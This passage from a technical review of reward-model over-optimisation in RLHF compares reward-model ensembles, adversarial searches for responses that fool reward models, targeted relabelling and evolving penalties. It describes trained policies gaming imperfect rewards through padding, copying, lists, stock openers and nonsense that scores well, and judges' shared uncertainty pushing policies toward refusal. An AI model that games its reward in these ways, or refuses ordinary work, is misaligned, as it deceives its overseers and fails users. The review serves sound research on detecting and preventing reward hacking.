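On held-out data, the 25 models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. They differed much more on the responses that optimisation selected. With the largest models, best-of-64 on Reddit summaries raised the selecting model's score by 2.21 points. Scores for the chosen summaries rose by 1.96 points under models from the same pretraining run, and by only 1.68 under models from other runs. An ensemble whose members share a pretraining run therefore misses some errors that a more varied ensemble can detect.

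Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. The table gives percentage win rates for best-of-N over the starting policy, with N = 64 for summaries and N = 32 for dialogue. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons.

| Reward | Summaries: 220M | Summaries: 770M | Summaries: 3B | Dialogue: 220M | Dialogue: 770M | Dialogue: 3B |
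|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 | 77.9 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 80.5 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 79.7 |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 72.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 79.2 |

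Varying the pretraining across the ensemble's reward models helped at every model size. Pessimism beat the plain mean only for the smallest models on summaries, so most of the benefit came from averaging. Hahami and colleagues explain that the minimum can do worse than the mean in a small or correlated ensemble because it discards every score but the lowest.

In RLHF, over-optimisation was also rarer when the ensemble's reward models had different pretraining. On summaries, with 770-million-parameter reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single model and from 1.66 to 1.56 with the same-pretraining ensemble, but raised it from 1.85 to 2.04 with the different-pretraining ensemble. Both ensembles used the mean of their models' scores. With the smallest reward models, even the different-pretraining ensemble over-optimised,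 and its score fell from −0.34 to −0.82. A single 770-million-parameter model did far better than those five small models, although they had more parameters in total.

Ensembles helped only slightly on factual news summaries, and the kind of ensemble made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models gave high scores to the same simple strategy, writing very little.

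They also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the comparisons, as a second judge for the first two tasks. Ensembles still beat single models when PaLM 2 was the judge, but RLHF showed more over-optimisation than it did with the T5 judge, which suggests that the T5 judge shared some of the reward models' errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported larger gains from ensembles, but the judge in its experiments had also supplied the training labels.

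### Lists, length and copying

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined how RLHF with 770-million-parameter reward models changed the policies' writing. In dialogue, lists made up about 8% of the responses in the comparison data, but about half of the policy's responses after training on the mean of the different-pretraining ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. The factual news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes a summary harder to contradict but less useful. Policies trained on individual ensemble members changed in the same directions.

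These measurements show a change in style but don't establish how much quality fell. Some readers may prefer longer summaries, and people in the comparison data slightly favoured both length and copying, but the trained policy went far beyond anything they had compared. The lists are also a weaker example of a shared error than the others, because their share reached about half with only three of the five individual reward models, so a more pessimistic rule than the mean might have limited them.

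Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose five reward models add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every 100 extra characters. At 500 extra characters, the average undeserved reward is 5 points and the standard deviation is 0.4. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average removes 8% of the undeserved reward at any length. Subtracting the variance instead works better on very long answers because the variance grows with the square of the extra length, but the penalised reward still rises up to 8,000 extra characters.

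An uncertainty estimate based on distance from the comparison data could flag a summary of unusual length even when all the models in the ensemble agree on its score, but it would miss a bias that also affects ordinary responses.

### Searching for responses that fool a reward model

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before using it to train a policy. Bukharin and colleagues did this by training a separate policy to write responses that a target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores badly. Their targets were three large reward models among the best on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the target scored the response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. The table gives success rates in per cent.

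| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The successful responses had defects that most readers would easily notice, such as nonsense in the middle of a long text. Each reward model had different weaknesses. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. Most of these failures therefore belong to e_k, the part of the error that disagreement can reveal. This result is partly due to the method, which rewards disagreement and has the acknowledged limitation that it can miss a bad response that all the reward models score highly.

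Llama 405B, used as a judge, recognised only 24% of the bad responses that fooled the reward model built on Llama, but most of those that fooled the other two targets. A judge may share a weakness with a reward model from the same family, though one comparison on 128 prompts is weak evidence.

Ordinary over-optimisation produced milder failures. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the optimal number of steps, it often still wrote good responses, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Eisenstein and colleagues found similar habits in policies trained on ensembles. A search for extreme disagreement may therefore find severe failures that are rare in ordinary training and miss the milder, more common ones.

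For adversarial training, the researchers paired each bad response with an ordinary one, labelled the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the comparison data. They trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

In a test with a gold model, the new reward models raised the peak gold score only slightly but greatly reduced the decline after it. In training with human comparisons, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another.

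### Making the members more different

Pretraining the reward models differently is the most direct way to make them disagree where they would otherwise share errors, and the T5 experiments support this approach. But the five models in those experiments had the same architecture and were pretrained on text from the same collection. Using models from different developers should add variety without the need to pretrain several models.

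*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy with evaluators from four model families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward was the evaluators' average log-probability of answering "Yes" when assessing a solution. Training still collapsed in its late stages, as it had with a single evaluator, and the policy appeared to find strategies that worked on all four evaluators. One of the evaluators was the policy itself, and the reward did not penalise disagreement between them, so the experiment does not rule out that such a penalty would have helped.

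Reward models that make different errors may also be getting harder to find. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. It also describes shared errors in the other direction, where judges are all unsure about acceptable answers. A policy trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, even when the verdicts come from a panel of judges.

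Pretraining the reward models differently cannot correct errors in the labels. If annotators favour answers that sound confident, every reward model trained on their choices will tend to score such answers higher.

### Fresh labels where the models disagree

A developer can use disagreement between reward models to decide which responses need new labels. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with three reward models and saved its responses. They kept the half on which the reward models disagreed most, then used gradients to estimate which of those would most influence the policy's training, and kept the top half. GPT-4 rated the remaining quarter from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the ratings to refine the reward models before training the policy again.

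A larger reward model scored the results. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, the new policy averaged 0.83 on helpfulness prompts, compared with 0.69 when GPT-4 rated a random quarter of the responses and 0.62 for ordinary PPO without new ratings. On harmlessness prompts, the scores were 0.80, 0.61 and 0.59, in the same order. Selecting by disagreement alone did worse than the full method, so the uncertainty estimate does not explain all of the gain over random selection.

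Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from choosing comparisons by disagreement. The results may differ because Gleave and Irving chose from an existing dataset, while Sun and colleagues chose from the responses of a policy in training, where unfamiliar text is more common.

New labels can reveal a shared error, but labelling only the responses on which the models disagree most directs effort away from those they all get wrong in the same way. Labelling some random high-scoring responses as well would address this. The labels also need to come from a source whose errors differ from those of the reward models. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, two outside judges from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so one judge's rating of an open-ended answer may be a poor measure of its quality.

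### Correcting known biases

Developers can search for a reward model's errors without an ensemble if they know in advance which responses are bad. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) trained a language model on reversed preferences, so that it would tend to write bad responses, and used the reward model to steer it towards high scores. They also steered a well-trained model towards good responses with low scores. This method can expose an error that every member of an ensemble shares, because it judges a response by how it was produced and not by a second reward model's score. Retraining on these failures made the reward models more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, and kept their ordinary accuracy.

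Correcting small biases may not require retraining the reward model. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discretizing Reward Models* that a policy can learn what causes score differences between equally good responses, so these differences are not random noise. Their method estimates uncertainty with dropout and gives responses with similar scores the same reward. In tests on instruction following and mathematics, it was never significantly worse than using the raw scores and was often much better.

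The theory behind the method assumes that a bias is smaller than the differences in real quality, which is not always true. One reward model scored answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. A player who had not won scored between the two, at −18.8, so grouping similar scores could not separate the right answers from the wrong one.

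*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on correcting the reward model. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to act as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose to about 60%, and its score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, rose and then fell. The researchers listed 20 such habits and retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 that penalised those habits. Its test accuracy stayed almost the same, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%, and a new policy over-optimised against it too, mostly in different ways.

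One alternative is to correct the reward while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads a sample of responses with their scores and may add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller language model checks every response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the score by half a point. On MindEval, this method raised the peak score from 3.69 to 3.92 and the average late in training from 3.39 to 3.84. On a creative writing benchmark, it raised the peak from 58.9 to 62.1.

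Unlike an ensemble penalty, this method can catch an error that all the reward models share, but only after the habit has appeared in several responses, and only if language models recognise the habit as a fault.
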